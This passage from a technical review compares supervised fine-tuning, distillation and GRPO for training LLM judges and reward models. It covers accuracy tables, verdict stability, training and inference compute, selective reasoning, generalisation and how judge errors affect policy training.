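GRPO alone made the judge worse on every task, and average accuracy fell by 6 points. Unreadable verdicts explain little of this drop. After GRPO alone, the judge erred on 31% of pairs, and 3.6% of those errors were unreadable verdicts, or about 1% of all pairs. Unreadable verdicts made up 2.3% of errors for the untrained model, 2.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.6% after both stages.

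De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that a medical judge needs medical knowledge before reinforcement learning can help. They may be right, but GRPO alone isn't generally harmful to a model of this kind. Whitehouse and colleagues, whose J1 recipe the medical study borrowed, used GRPO alone to improve a Llama judge of the same size on general tasks.

A faulty or unlucky training run is another possibility. The paper reports one run of each method. It also leaves out experiments with Qwen models because, when trained with the same software, the models produced many unreadable outputs. Repeating the GRPO run with a few random seeds would help separate these explanations.

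Even a reliable repeat wouldn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because the supervised judge learned from a much stronger model's reasoning about medical pairs, while the judge trained with GRPO alone received only a reward for each verdict. A fairer test would fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on its own correct judgments and compare that with GRPO on the same pairs. The researchers also had hardware for only one size of model, and larger models may respond differently.

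### What GRPO adds after distillation

Researchers at Meta and Yale made a related comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 models to score single responses from 0 to 9, using scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, as gold labels. They trained some judges to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before applying GRPO, and trained others with GRPO alone.

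They measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Judge | GRPO alone | Distillation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.10 | 85.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.99 | 89.34 |

The test set had 738 examples, and the difference for the smaller judge is probably too small to matter. For the larger judge, distillation removed about a quarter of the remaining disagreement. But gpt-oss-120b supplied the reasoning, the training scores and the test scores, so the distilled judge may partly have learned that model's tendencies. The result doesn't show that the judge would agree better with people.

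The researchers attribute most of the GRPO stage's improvement to fewer broken outputs. After distillation, the judges produced broken outputs 5–10% of the time, for example by repeating themselves without stopping, and GRPO reduced this to less than 1%. In the medical study, by contrast, unreadable verdicts were already rare after supervised fine-tuning, so the 4-point gain on its structured tasks must have come mostly from better verdicts.

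The value of distillation also depended on the length of the copied reasoning. When gpt-oss-120b wrote very short reasoning, the distilled 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 43 tokens of reasoning and reached an agreement of 79.88, well below the 85.99 from GRPO alone. Medium-length reasoning, about 200 tokens, matched GRPO alone, and only long reasoning, about 980 tokens, did better.

The researchers also trained pairwise judges. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 79.8% of pairs when it gave only a verdict and 85.0% when it reasoned first. Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts raised the verdict-only judge's agreement to 90.0%, and distillation followed by GRPO raised the reasoning judge's to 94.8%. Both judges gained about ten points, so the reasoning judge kept the lead of about five points that it had before training.

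### Studies in which GRPO beat supervised training

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO alone performed best. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on JudgeLM, a dataset of about 100,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4. Each judge reads both responses in a pair and scores each from 1 to 10. They tested the judges on held-out JudgeLM pairs and on PandaLM, which has about 1,000 pairs with human labels. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the gold label.

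| Base model | JudgeLM: supervised | JudgeLM: GRPO alone | PandaLM: supervised | PandaLM: GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 83.6% | 83.7% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 82.0% | 83.7% | 73.6% | 78.3% |

In the paper's example, the two judges differ in output order as well as training algorithm. The supervised judge gives its scores before its explanation, so the scores can't depend on the explanation. It gave 5 to each of two sets of notes on American history, although all three annotators preferred the second. The GRPO judge's output starts with reasoning, which describes the first set as vague and repetitive, and then gives scores of 2 and 9.

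Besides the reward for correct verdicts, a judge also earned extra for scores close to GPT-4's and a small bonus for a score gap at least as wide as GPT-4's. Using GPT-4's scores was fair, because the supervised judge had learned from them too. But when trained without these additions, the larger GRPO judge agreed with 75.8% of PandaLM labels, which removes more than half of its lead.

Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO helps most where judging requires reasoning. Across five categories of PandaLM pairs, its lead in F1 score rose from zero to 4.5 points as the share of pairs rated as needing reasoning rose from 7% to 29%. Each category has only 104 to 195 pairs, and the ratings look unreliable. One example asks for a solution to:

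$$x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$$

The responses are *x* = 2 and *x* = 0. The rater gave the pair 3 out of 10, explaining that *x* = 2 is easy to verify as correct. But *x* = 2 gives −20, so both responses are wrong, and the annotators recorded a tie. A rater can judge a pair easy because it has missed what makes the two responses close in quality.

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison that included scalar reward models. The researchers used HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF, and added 707 judgments written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, to every training set. To find useful pairs for these judgments, they had judges assess each candidate pair three times and kept those that received at least one wrong verdict.

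For supervised training with reasoning, whenever the judge's verdict was wrong, a second model received the correct verdict and wrote an argument for it. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench. The last row gives the accuracy of the better of two reinforcement learning methods, which was GRPO for HelpSteer2.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF |
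|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 68.8% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| The 707 judgments only | 76.5% | 76.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Supervised, verdict only | 54.6% | 72.2% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 74.8% | 72.2% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9% | 79.7% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 81.1% | 85.3% | 82.0% |

Reinforcement learning did best in every column, but its lead over the scalar reward model ranged from 0.2 to 8 points. The reinforcement learning row also has a slight advantage because it shows the better of two methods, chosen by their benchmark scores. In the third column, the paper reports identical results in every category for supervised training with reasoning and for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, so one set may be a copying error.

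When the judge wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was lower in all four columns after thousands of supervised judgments were added to the original 707, slightly in some and clearly in others. This fits the concern that judgments selected or written to match a label often contain poor reasons for it. Reinforcement learning used the same labels without requiring the judge to copy those reasons.

### Explaining the disagreement

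The studies differ in what the supervised judge was trained to copy. The table compares results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Supervised | GRPO alone | Supervised, then GRPO | Source of the supervised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Oliveira and colleagues, five medical tasks | 79% | 69% | 81% | Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning |
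| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, agreement | – | 85.99 | 89.34 | gpt-oss-120b's reasoning |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama on HelpSteer2 | 74.8% | 80.8% | 84.1% | Mostly the trained models' own arguments |
| Chen and colleagues, PandaLM | 73.6% | 78.3% | – | GPT-4's scores, then an explanation |

In the third row, the combined method used only the 707 DeepSeek-R1 judgments for its supervised stage.

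GRPO alone beat supervised training where the supervised text added little useful reasoning to the labels. Good reasoning from a much stronger teacher gives the supervised judge information it wouldn't get from GRPO alone, and the weak result from 43-token reasoning supports this explanation. The explanation doesn't cover why GRPO alone made the medical judge worse than an untrained one.

All three studies that combined a supervised stage with GRPO found the combination better than GRPO alone. Huang and colleagues gained 3.3 points from a supervised stage of only 707 examples. The only evidence on close pairs comes from the medical study, where the comparison depends on an unusually poor GRPO run.

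One experiment in *Think-J* probably isn't evidence about close pairs, though it appears to be. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by the gap between the scores that another reward model gave the two responses, and trained on each group separately. On the two groups with the lowest gaps, the accuracy of scalar reward models fell sharply, even below random guessing, while their own judge's accuracy remained fairly stable.

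Training on arbitrary labels should give about 50% accuracy. A result below that suggests many labels in those groups were reversed. GRPO has some protection against this, because wrong labels have no effect on unanimous groups. A scalar reward model starts without a working score, so it has no existing judgment to counteract a wrong label. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wrong labels than about small differences in quality.

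### Stability during training

A training method can be accurate on average and still be unreliable, because a small change in settings ruins some runs. In *Think-J*, verdict-only fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 raised Qwen's accuracy by 6 points and lowered Llama's by 14. Reinforcement learning was just as sensitive to its reward. These are results for the GRPO judges trained on HelpSteer2:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
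|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 86.5% | 77.4% |
| Best setting | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| No penalty for a broken format | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| Heavy weight on strength of preference | 74.8% | 78.3% |

Two of these settings left the larger judge worse than it was without training. The format penalty matters because an unreadable verdict otherwise earns the same reward as a wrong one. If the judge is right 10% of the time on a pair, a readable verdict earns only 0.1 more on average than an unreadable one. A penalty of 0.5 raises that difference to 0.6, so the reward clearly favors readable verdicts even on pairs the judge usually gets wrong.

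Under the strength reward, the judge had to state how much better the chosen response was, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. This could be useful for near-tied pairs, but it raised the larger judge's accuracy by only one point at a light weight and lowered the smaller judge's accuracy. The printed formula adds the size of the judge's error to its reward, so a reimplementation should subtract it. If the original code matched the formula, that would explain why a heavier weight did so much damage.

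The choice of algorithm also mattered. With Llama, PPO reached 73.2%, compared with 84.1% for GRPO and 84.0% for Reinforce++. PPO trains a second model to predict rewards, while Reinforce++ is a similar method without one. Huang and colleagues blame the second model for making training less stable.

All four studies report one score per method, with no range across random seeds. Significance tests such as those in the medical study account for the choice of test pairs but not for random variation between training runs. The two J1 judges that should have been equivalent differed by nearly 3 points on some benchmarks. A gain of 3 or 4 points from one run therefore needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

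### Stability of verdicts

A finished judge can also be unstable, changing its verdict when asked the same question again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured this for four ready-made judges. Each judge compared ten models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with a fixed baseline answer to each prompt, and judged all 5,000 pairs ten times. The answers and the judge's version stayed the same, and the temperature was zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next token.

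| Judge | Chance that two runs disagree | Pairs with any change in ten runs | Chance of disagreement on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 12.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | about 14% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | about 9% | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | about 0.4% | 34.0% |

Ayyagari treats the pairs on which a judge ever changed its verdict as a stand-in for close calls. On those pairs, two runs disagree roughly 40% of the time. That number is easy to misread, because the method selects pairs for being unstable and then measures their instability. If *a* of ten verdicts favour one response and the rest favour the other, the share of run pairs that disagree is:

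$$\frac{a(10-a)}{45}$$

This is 20% when a single verdict differs and 56% when the verdicts split evenly. If every split from one–nine to nine–one is equally common, the average is 41%. The last column is therefore similar across judges, even for Haiku, whose verdicts almost never change. The share of pairs with any change is a better measure of a judge's stability, and it varies more than thirtyfold. To measure how unstable judges are on near-tied pairs, a developer would need to select the pairs another way, such as by annotators' votes.

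The causes are also uncertain. Cloud services process requests in batches, and small rounding differences between batches can change which token is most probable. Ayyagari considers this a likely cause but did not test it. A service that returns stored copies of earlier answers could also make a judge look more stable than it is, which might explain part of Haiku's result.

De Oliveira and colleagues didn't train any judges themselves. To examine the effect of training, they ran each judge three times on every medical pair, with random sampling. The table shows the share of pairs that a judge got right in some runs but not in others.

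| Task | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO alone | Supervised, then GRPO | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial summaries | 14% | 6% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Clinical formulas | 7% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| MedBullets | 5% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 1% |
| MedQA | 4% | 9% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| PubMedQA | 8% | 6% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| Average | 8% | 6% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

When three runs are mixed, two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance that two runs differ is two thirds of these figures. That is about 5% for the untrained judge and 3% after both stages of training, close to Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 in Ayyagari's study, although the tasks and sampling differ. The paper also plots this measure for each rank-gap band but doesn't list the values in its tables.

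On clinical formulas, GRPO alone made the judge more stable but less accurate. Its majority verdict was right on only 57% of pairs, yet its runs disagreed with each other on just 3%. If each run were an independent guess with a 57% chance of being right, the runs would disagree on about 74% of pairs. So the judge was following some consistent rule that had little to do with which response was better. A bias toward the first response would produce this pattern, and testing each pair in both orders would have revealed such a bias.

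Chen and colleagues did test both orders. Their 7-billion-parameter GRPO judge gave consistent verdicts on 84.5% of JudgeLM pairs, up from 77.1% before training. When its verdicts were inconsistent, the model favoured the first response slightly more often than the second before training, but favoured the second about twice as often as the first afterwards. They don't report this test for the supervised judge trained from the same model.

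A scalar reward model avoids most of this instability because it doesn't sample text and scores each response without seeing the other. Tiny numerical differences could still reverse its ranking when the two scores are nearly equal.

Random changes in verdicts do less harm when many verdicts are averaged than when a single pair is judged. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini's top five contained the same models in all ten runs, but two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, swapped places in four of them. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as always favouring one position or style.

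## What training and running each kind of judge costs

Training a judge requires labels and computation, and running it requires computation for every verdict. Close pairs need more votes per label and more sampled judgments per verdict, because each vote or judgment carries less information about which response is better. A training step takes about the same amount of computation however close the pair is.

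### Labels

Prices per vote vary, but near-tied pairs need more votes to label reliably. If 80% of people prefer one response, a majority vote of three annotators picks it about 90% of the time, but if only 55% prefer it, the same reliability takes about 160 annotators. For training data, a developer can instead collect one vote on each of 160 such pairs and let the errors partly cancel, but the judge then has to train on 160 pairs instead of one. Pairs made by editing a known answer need no votes.

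Generating text with a teacher model also costs more for close pairs, because more of the text fails the filter. Each of VA-Judger's training examples for hard pairs took about two attempts.

Written reasoning may reduce the number of labels a judge needs, though each verdict then takes more compute. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs to compare responses either with a one-token verdict or by reasoning first. Its accuracy, averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, was 77.6% with the one-token verdict and 84.2% with reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model built on the same base, reached 83.2% after training on 20 million annotations. The comparison is rough, because the datasets differ in more than size and the scalar model scores each response separately.

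### Training compute

Researchers usually report training compute in GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a supervised epoch (one pass through about 164,000 examples) took around 80 GPU-hours, or 10 hours on eight A100 processors. Judges that output only a score did best after one or two epochs, compared with two or three for judges that copied a teacher model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning with GRPO took around 640 GPU-hours per 100 steps, or 20 hours on 32 A100s. The best judges came after 100 to 200 steps.

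Training a score-only judge took 80–160 GPU-hours, and training a judge with distillation followed by GRPO took 800–1,520. These totals are approximate because the researchers give a single training time per epoch for models of several sizes.

Zhang and colleagues report a different ranking in their paper on REAL. They took the figures for the two supervised judges from those judges' papers. Their standard reinforcement learning is like GRPO but compares each judgment with the average of the others in its group.

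| Judge | Training | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion parameters | Supervised | 8 A100s (40 GB) | 800 |
| TRACT, 7 billion | Supervised, two stages | 1 RTX A6000 | 100 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, 7 billion | Exact-match reward | 8 A100s (80 GB) | 100 |
| REAL, 7 billion | Reward from expected score | 8 A100s (80 GB) | 100 |
| REAL, 32 billion | Reward from expected score | 16 A100s (80 GB) | 500 |

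Much of the difference comes from how many judgments each method processes:

$$\text{supervised} = \text{epochs} \times \text{examples} \qquad \text{GRPO} = \text{steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{rollouts}$$

The first study sampled eight judgments per prompt with a batch size of 2,048. If the batch size counts prompts, as it usually does in the software the researchers used, 100 steps produced about 1.6 million judgments, ten times as many as a supervised epoch. The number of judgments therefore explains nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours, which were eight times as high.

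Output length also affects training compute. A GRPO step took 6.4 GPU-hours in that study but 0.5 for Zhang and colleagues' smaller judge, even though they sampled 16 judgments per prompt. They capped each judgment at 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, and they probably used smaller batches.

The table also leaves out some of the work. TRACT's second stage trains on reasoning the model wrote itself, and the 100 GPU-hours exclude the time spent writing it. Zhang and colleagues started their 7-billion-parameter runs from TRACT's finished model, so a developer starting from scratch would need to run both stages, which would take at least 200 GPU-hours. GPU-hours on different hardware also aren't directly comparable, because an A100 does roughly twice as much work per hour as an A6000. Prometheus 2 was trained on both pairwise and pointwise data, which helps explain its 800 GPU-hours.

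The first study's figures exclude the teacher, gpt-oss-120b. If its reasoning was about as long as the distilled judge's, labelling the training set took around 160 million tokens, a tenth of what 100 GRPO steps generated. Every method in the study used those labels, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison between them. A developer with human labels would need to run a teacher only for distillation.

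A supervised stage can also work without a teacher's reasoning. Wu and colleagues first trained their judge on verdicts alone, then applied GRPO to its written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter judge's verdicts with reasoning were 88.2% accurate on RM-Bench and 72.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 83.4% and 70.7% after GRPO alone.

GRPO wastes less computation on close pairs because fewer of their groups are unanimous, and unanimous groups provide no training signal. When the judge gets a pair right 95% of the time, a developer has to sample about three groups of eight to get one that provides a signal. The saving on close pairs is worthwhile only if their labels are reliable.

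### The cost of one verdict

A scalar reward model needs only a single pass over its input, while a reasoning judge must also write its judgment one token at a time, which is much slower. In the first study, the three distilled Qwen3-8B judges show how much agreement with the teacher those tokens buy:

| Average reasoning length | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Gain per 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
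| 43 tokens | 79.88 | – |
| 200 tokens | 85.99 | 3.9 |
| 982 tokens | 89.34 | 0.4 |

The first 157 extra tokens raised agreement nearly twice as much as the next 781. Some of that first gain may have come from the training data. The researchers kept only examples on which the teacher reached the same score with long reasoning, which left about 125,000 for the shortest version and about 165,000 for the others. The missing examples were probably harder than average. The results cover responses in general, so they don't show whether longer reasoning helps more on near-tied ones.

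Using a larger model is an alternative to longer reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter judge that the same researchers fine-tuned to output only a score reached 87.82, above the smaller judge with 200 tokens of reasoning. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the larger judge needs about 28 trillion operations, while the smaller one needs 32 trillion to process the input and write 982 tokens. The larger judge would also answer sooner, because it processes the whole input at once, while the smaller one must also write its reasoning one token at a time. But agreement on a fixed test set is only part of what matters if the judge will be used to train a policy.

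Close pairs need more samples per verdict as well. Suppose a pointwise judge's scores for the same response have a standard deviation *s*, and the true gap between two responses is *g*. For the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, the judge must score each response this many times:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{g}\right)^2$$

If a judge's repeated scores for a response have a standard deviation of half a point, separating two responses that are one point apart takes two scores per response, and separating two that are 0.2 points apart takes 48 per response. At 982 tokens a score, judging a single pair with the 0.2-point gap takes about 94,000 tokens.

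Running a judge can take more compute than training it. In one study, policy training used 32 A100s for the policy and another 32 to host the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Hosting the judge therefore took about 3,840 GPU-hours, at least two and a half times as many as training it.

### Scoring many responses

A pointwise judge makes *n* judgments to score *n* responses. A pairwise judge that compares every pair makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or twice as many if it judges each pair in both orders.

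| Responses per prompt | Pointwise | Every pair, one order | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 992 |

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, training a policy with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. At that rate, the 120-hour run with a pointwise judge would take a month with a pairwise one. The policy wrote eight responses per prompt, so judging every pair in both orders would require seven times as many judgments as scoring each response once. Total training time would grow only about sixfold because the time the policy spends writing and learning doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. Judging each pair in one order would require only 3.5 times as many judgments, but each would take longer than a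 pointwise judgment because the judge has to read two responses.

Developers can skip some of the comparisons. *IRPM* describes earlier methods that use a knockout tournament, where the number of comparisons grows roughly with *n* log *n*, or compare each response with a single reference, where it grows with *n*. The reference method works well for true ties, since two equally good responses will often both win or both lose. It is less useful when one response is slightly better, because both can beat the reference and earn the same reward.

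*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tested repeated tournaments for training a policy to write long texts. Three tournaments took 21 judge calls per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and cut training from 88.59 hours to 67.77. If every call takes the same time and nothing else changed, judging accounted for about 94% of the longer run's time. In this test, the policy trained with tournaments also scored 6 points higher overall.

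### Reasoning only when the judge is uncertain

Many pairs are easy enough to judge without reasoning, so a developer can ask for a quick answer first and request reasoning only when the judge seems unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two ways to measure this uncertainty, from the judge's token probabilities or from how often its verdict changes when someone repeats the question. Both measures correlate with accuracy.

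The model in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first gives five short answers. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several longer solutions, and a small scoring model picks the best. In one set of mathematics problems, 58% needed no long reasoning.

The paper claims that selective reasoning cut average response time by 62% and computation by 49%, but its own table shows savings of about a third in each. Response time fell from 3.4 seconds to 2.2, and computation from 23.4 trillion operations to 15.7. The 49% is how much computation rises when the model uses long reasoning on every problem instead of selectively. Accuracy was 78.4% with selective reasoning and 75.2% with reasoning on every problem. Anyone reimplementing the method should know that the paper's appendix describes a different trigger, which checks whether the model's first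 answer already contains reasoning.

These savings may not carry over to response pairs. Five wrong guesses at a mathematics problem seldom agree, but a pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts. If it picks at random, at least four of five verdicts will agree 37.5% of the time, and it would skip reasoning on those pairs. Requiring all five to agree would reduce this to 6.25%.

Wu and colleagues tested selective reasoning on response pairs directly. Their judge assigns probabilities to A and B as its first token. If it is unsure, the developer adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the judge reason before it chooses. Despite the word, it still has to pick a winner. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge:

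| Benchmark | Verdict only | Always reasons | Reasons when unsure | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |

Selective reasoning barely changed accuracy on any benchmark, but it saved little compute on the hardest one. That benchmark's pairs resemble those in policy training, in that one model writes both responses. If most pairs in policy training are like the benchmark's, the judge will reason about nearly all of them, and selective reasoning will use almost as much compute as reasoning every time.

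### Whether uncertainty picks out near ties

Wu and colleagues' trigger for reasoning requires both a small gap between the probabilities of A and B and a higher probability than usual on irrelevant tokens. A near-tied pair will often meet the first condition but not necessarily the second. For example, a judge that gives 51% to A and 49% to B would skip reasoning because no probability is left for other tokens. The small saving on JudgeBench suggests that this seldom happens, but a developer who cares about close pairs could drop the second condition.

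Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, deliberately avoid using a small margin as the trigger. Their reward model reads both responses and calculates a raw margin *g*, then divides it by an uncertainty *u*:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{g}{u} \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda v}$$

Here *v* is larger for pairs unlike those in the training data, and λ controls how much weight *v* gets. Pairs with a high *u* go to DeepSeek-R1, a much more expensive judge that can also call a tie. The reward model's accuracy fell as *u* rose, and sending these pairs to the stronger judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

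Xu and colleagues argue that a small margin *g* reflects ambiguity in people's preferences, which a stronger judge can't remove. This is true when people's tastes differ, but a reward model that hasn't learned to check algebra may also give a small margin to two solutions that differ only by a minus sign. A stronger judge could find that error. However, if the reward model has seen many similar problems, *u* will be low and the pair will never reach the stronger judge.

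A trigger based on *u* therefore flags unfamiliar pairs, while one based on a small margin flags close calls whether or not they have a right answer. Both miss pairs on which a judge is consistently wrong, for example because it always prefers the first response. An extra check that takes little compute is to get a quick verdict with the responses in each order and trigger reasoning if the two verdicts disagree. Before relying on any trigger, a developer could run it on pairs with known quality gaps, such as edited answers ranked by error, and record how often it leads to reasoning for each size of gap.

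## Generalisation to new tasks and use in policy training

A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the claim that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised training memorises. If this holds for judges, it is a strong reason to prefer GRPO. The main tests of the claim used models trained to solve problems, not to judge responses, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. Judges also face a shift that problem solvers don't, because a policy trained on a judge's scores soon writes responses unlike any the judge has seen.

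### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is filtered distillation with the model as its own teacher. Both methods used the same 4-billion-parameter base model, problems and answer-checking program. In each problem, the model had to start with a range of whole numbers, filter and transform them in several steps, and give a single number as the answer.

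The table shows average accuracy over three training runs on the same 73 problems. The untrained model has one result.

| Training | 300 test problems | 200 harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% | 28.5% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 31.5% |

GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than one-round rejection sampling on the test problems. GRPO had sampled more answers during training, but it also scored 8.4 and 9.2 points higher on two other problem sets where both methods used the same number of samples. Chaudhry tuned only the rejection-sampling runs, so poor settings are unlikely to explain their lower scores.

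But the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so this lead shows that GRPO learned the task better and doesn't show that it generalised better. The harder problems, which have wider ranges and six to eight steps instead of two to five, are a fairer test of generalisation. GRPO led by only 3.0 points on these, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 8.5. About 35% of its answers hit the length limit and scored zero, compared with 15% after rejection sampling. Chaudhry therefore draws no conclusion about the harder problems.

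Most of GRPO's gain came from problems the base model seldom solved. Rejection sampling yields few correct answers to these problems. Hard problems made up a third of a training set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter. Close pairs cause a similar shortage for judges, but a milder one because lucky guesses also pass the filter.

### What better supervised data changes

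Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave supervised training too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training did worse than GRPO when it used one correct solution per problem, while GRPO used eight solutions per problem. Supervised training matched GRPO when both used the same total of about 138,000 solutions.

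A mixture of solutions from two models did better still. But 90% of the mixture came from the model that GRPO had already trained, so a developer would have to run reinforcement learning first. About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain useful steps. Wrong judgments are less likely to help a judge, because they argue for the worse response.

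Answer format may also explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the GRPO model scored 45.7. A model fine-tuned on one solution per problem from a larger model scored 1.1, far below random guessing, probably because the grading software couldn't read its answers.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute RL's better generalisation to examples that GRPO ignores but supervised training uses. They had a vision-language model answer each training question eight times. If all eight answers are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal, but supervised training still pushes the model to reproduce the gold answer. These questions made up 13.5% of one training set, and training on hard questions produced larger gradients than training on easier ones.

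Supervised training generalised better than GRPO when it left out the questions the model always got wrong. On images and descriptions unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% after ordinary supervised training, 59.5% after GRPO and 62.1% after filtered supervised training. GRPO was also less stable. Its accuracy fell sharply between steps 300 and 400 on one test and between steps 100 and 200 on another, while the filtered supervised runs stayed steady.

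Chaudhry tried a similar filter on the rejection-sampling data, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues removed gold answers that the model could not have found by itself, and rejection-sampling data contains no such answers.

The pairs a judge gets wrong in all eight verdicts include mislabelled pairs and pairs on which it has a consistent bias. Removing these pairs before supervised training would take little effort, but it would leave nearly all near-tied pairs in the data, even those with no right answer, because a judge that guesses is seldom wrong all eight times.

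Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that a model can learn to ignore instructions that never change during training. This third cause is probably the most relevant to judges. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then renamed the commands, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. A Qwen model fine-tuned on correct moves solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones. It solved 93% when the researchers showed it the new instructions but accepted the old commands.

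They corrected this by using different command names in each training example. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the training text. The last two columns average three variants each.

| Training of the Qwen model | Original puzzles | Renamed commands | Larger grids or more boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| Moves only, varied commands | 91% | 88% | 32% |
| With reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% |
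| With reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 90% | 67% | 27% |

Varied instructions helped with new commands, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The comparison with GRPO is less secure because the reasoning came from a model already trained on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, and because Lin and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its test scores. GRPO also did better in one case, a card game with five cards instead of four, where it solved 37% with a Llama model, compared with 23% for the best supervised method.

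Developers often train judges on thousands of pairs with one fixed set of instructions. A judge trained that way might ignore a new criterion in its prompt, or never call a tie because its training didn't allow ties. Developers could instead vary the criteria, the verdict names and whether ties are allowed, with gold labels that follow each version of the instructions. None of these studies tested this approach on judges.

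Direct evidence on judges is limited and mildly favours reinforcement learning, since the gains in *JudgeLRM* and *REAL* were larger on benchmarks that differed from the training data. Neither result is specific to near-tied pairs. According to the studies of problem solving, much of an apparent difference between algorithms can come from the amount, source and variety of the training text.

### When the policy learns from the judge's scores

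A judge's errors matter more in policy training than in a benchmark, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge overrates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which errors do the most harm. They start from a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

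Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of writing response *y*, *r* is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further. If both true quality and the judge's scores are percentiles from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's responses, the formula gives the chance that a response from the new policy is truly better than one from the old policy:

| Judge's errors | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
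|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Ranks the best tenth in reverse order | 89% | 91% |
| Ranks the other nine tenths in reverse order | 64% | 99% |

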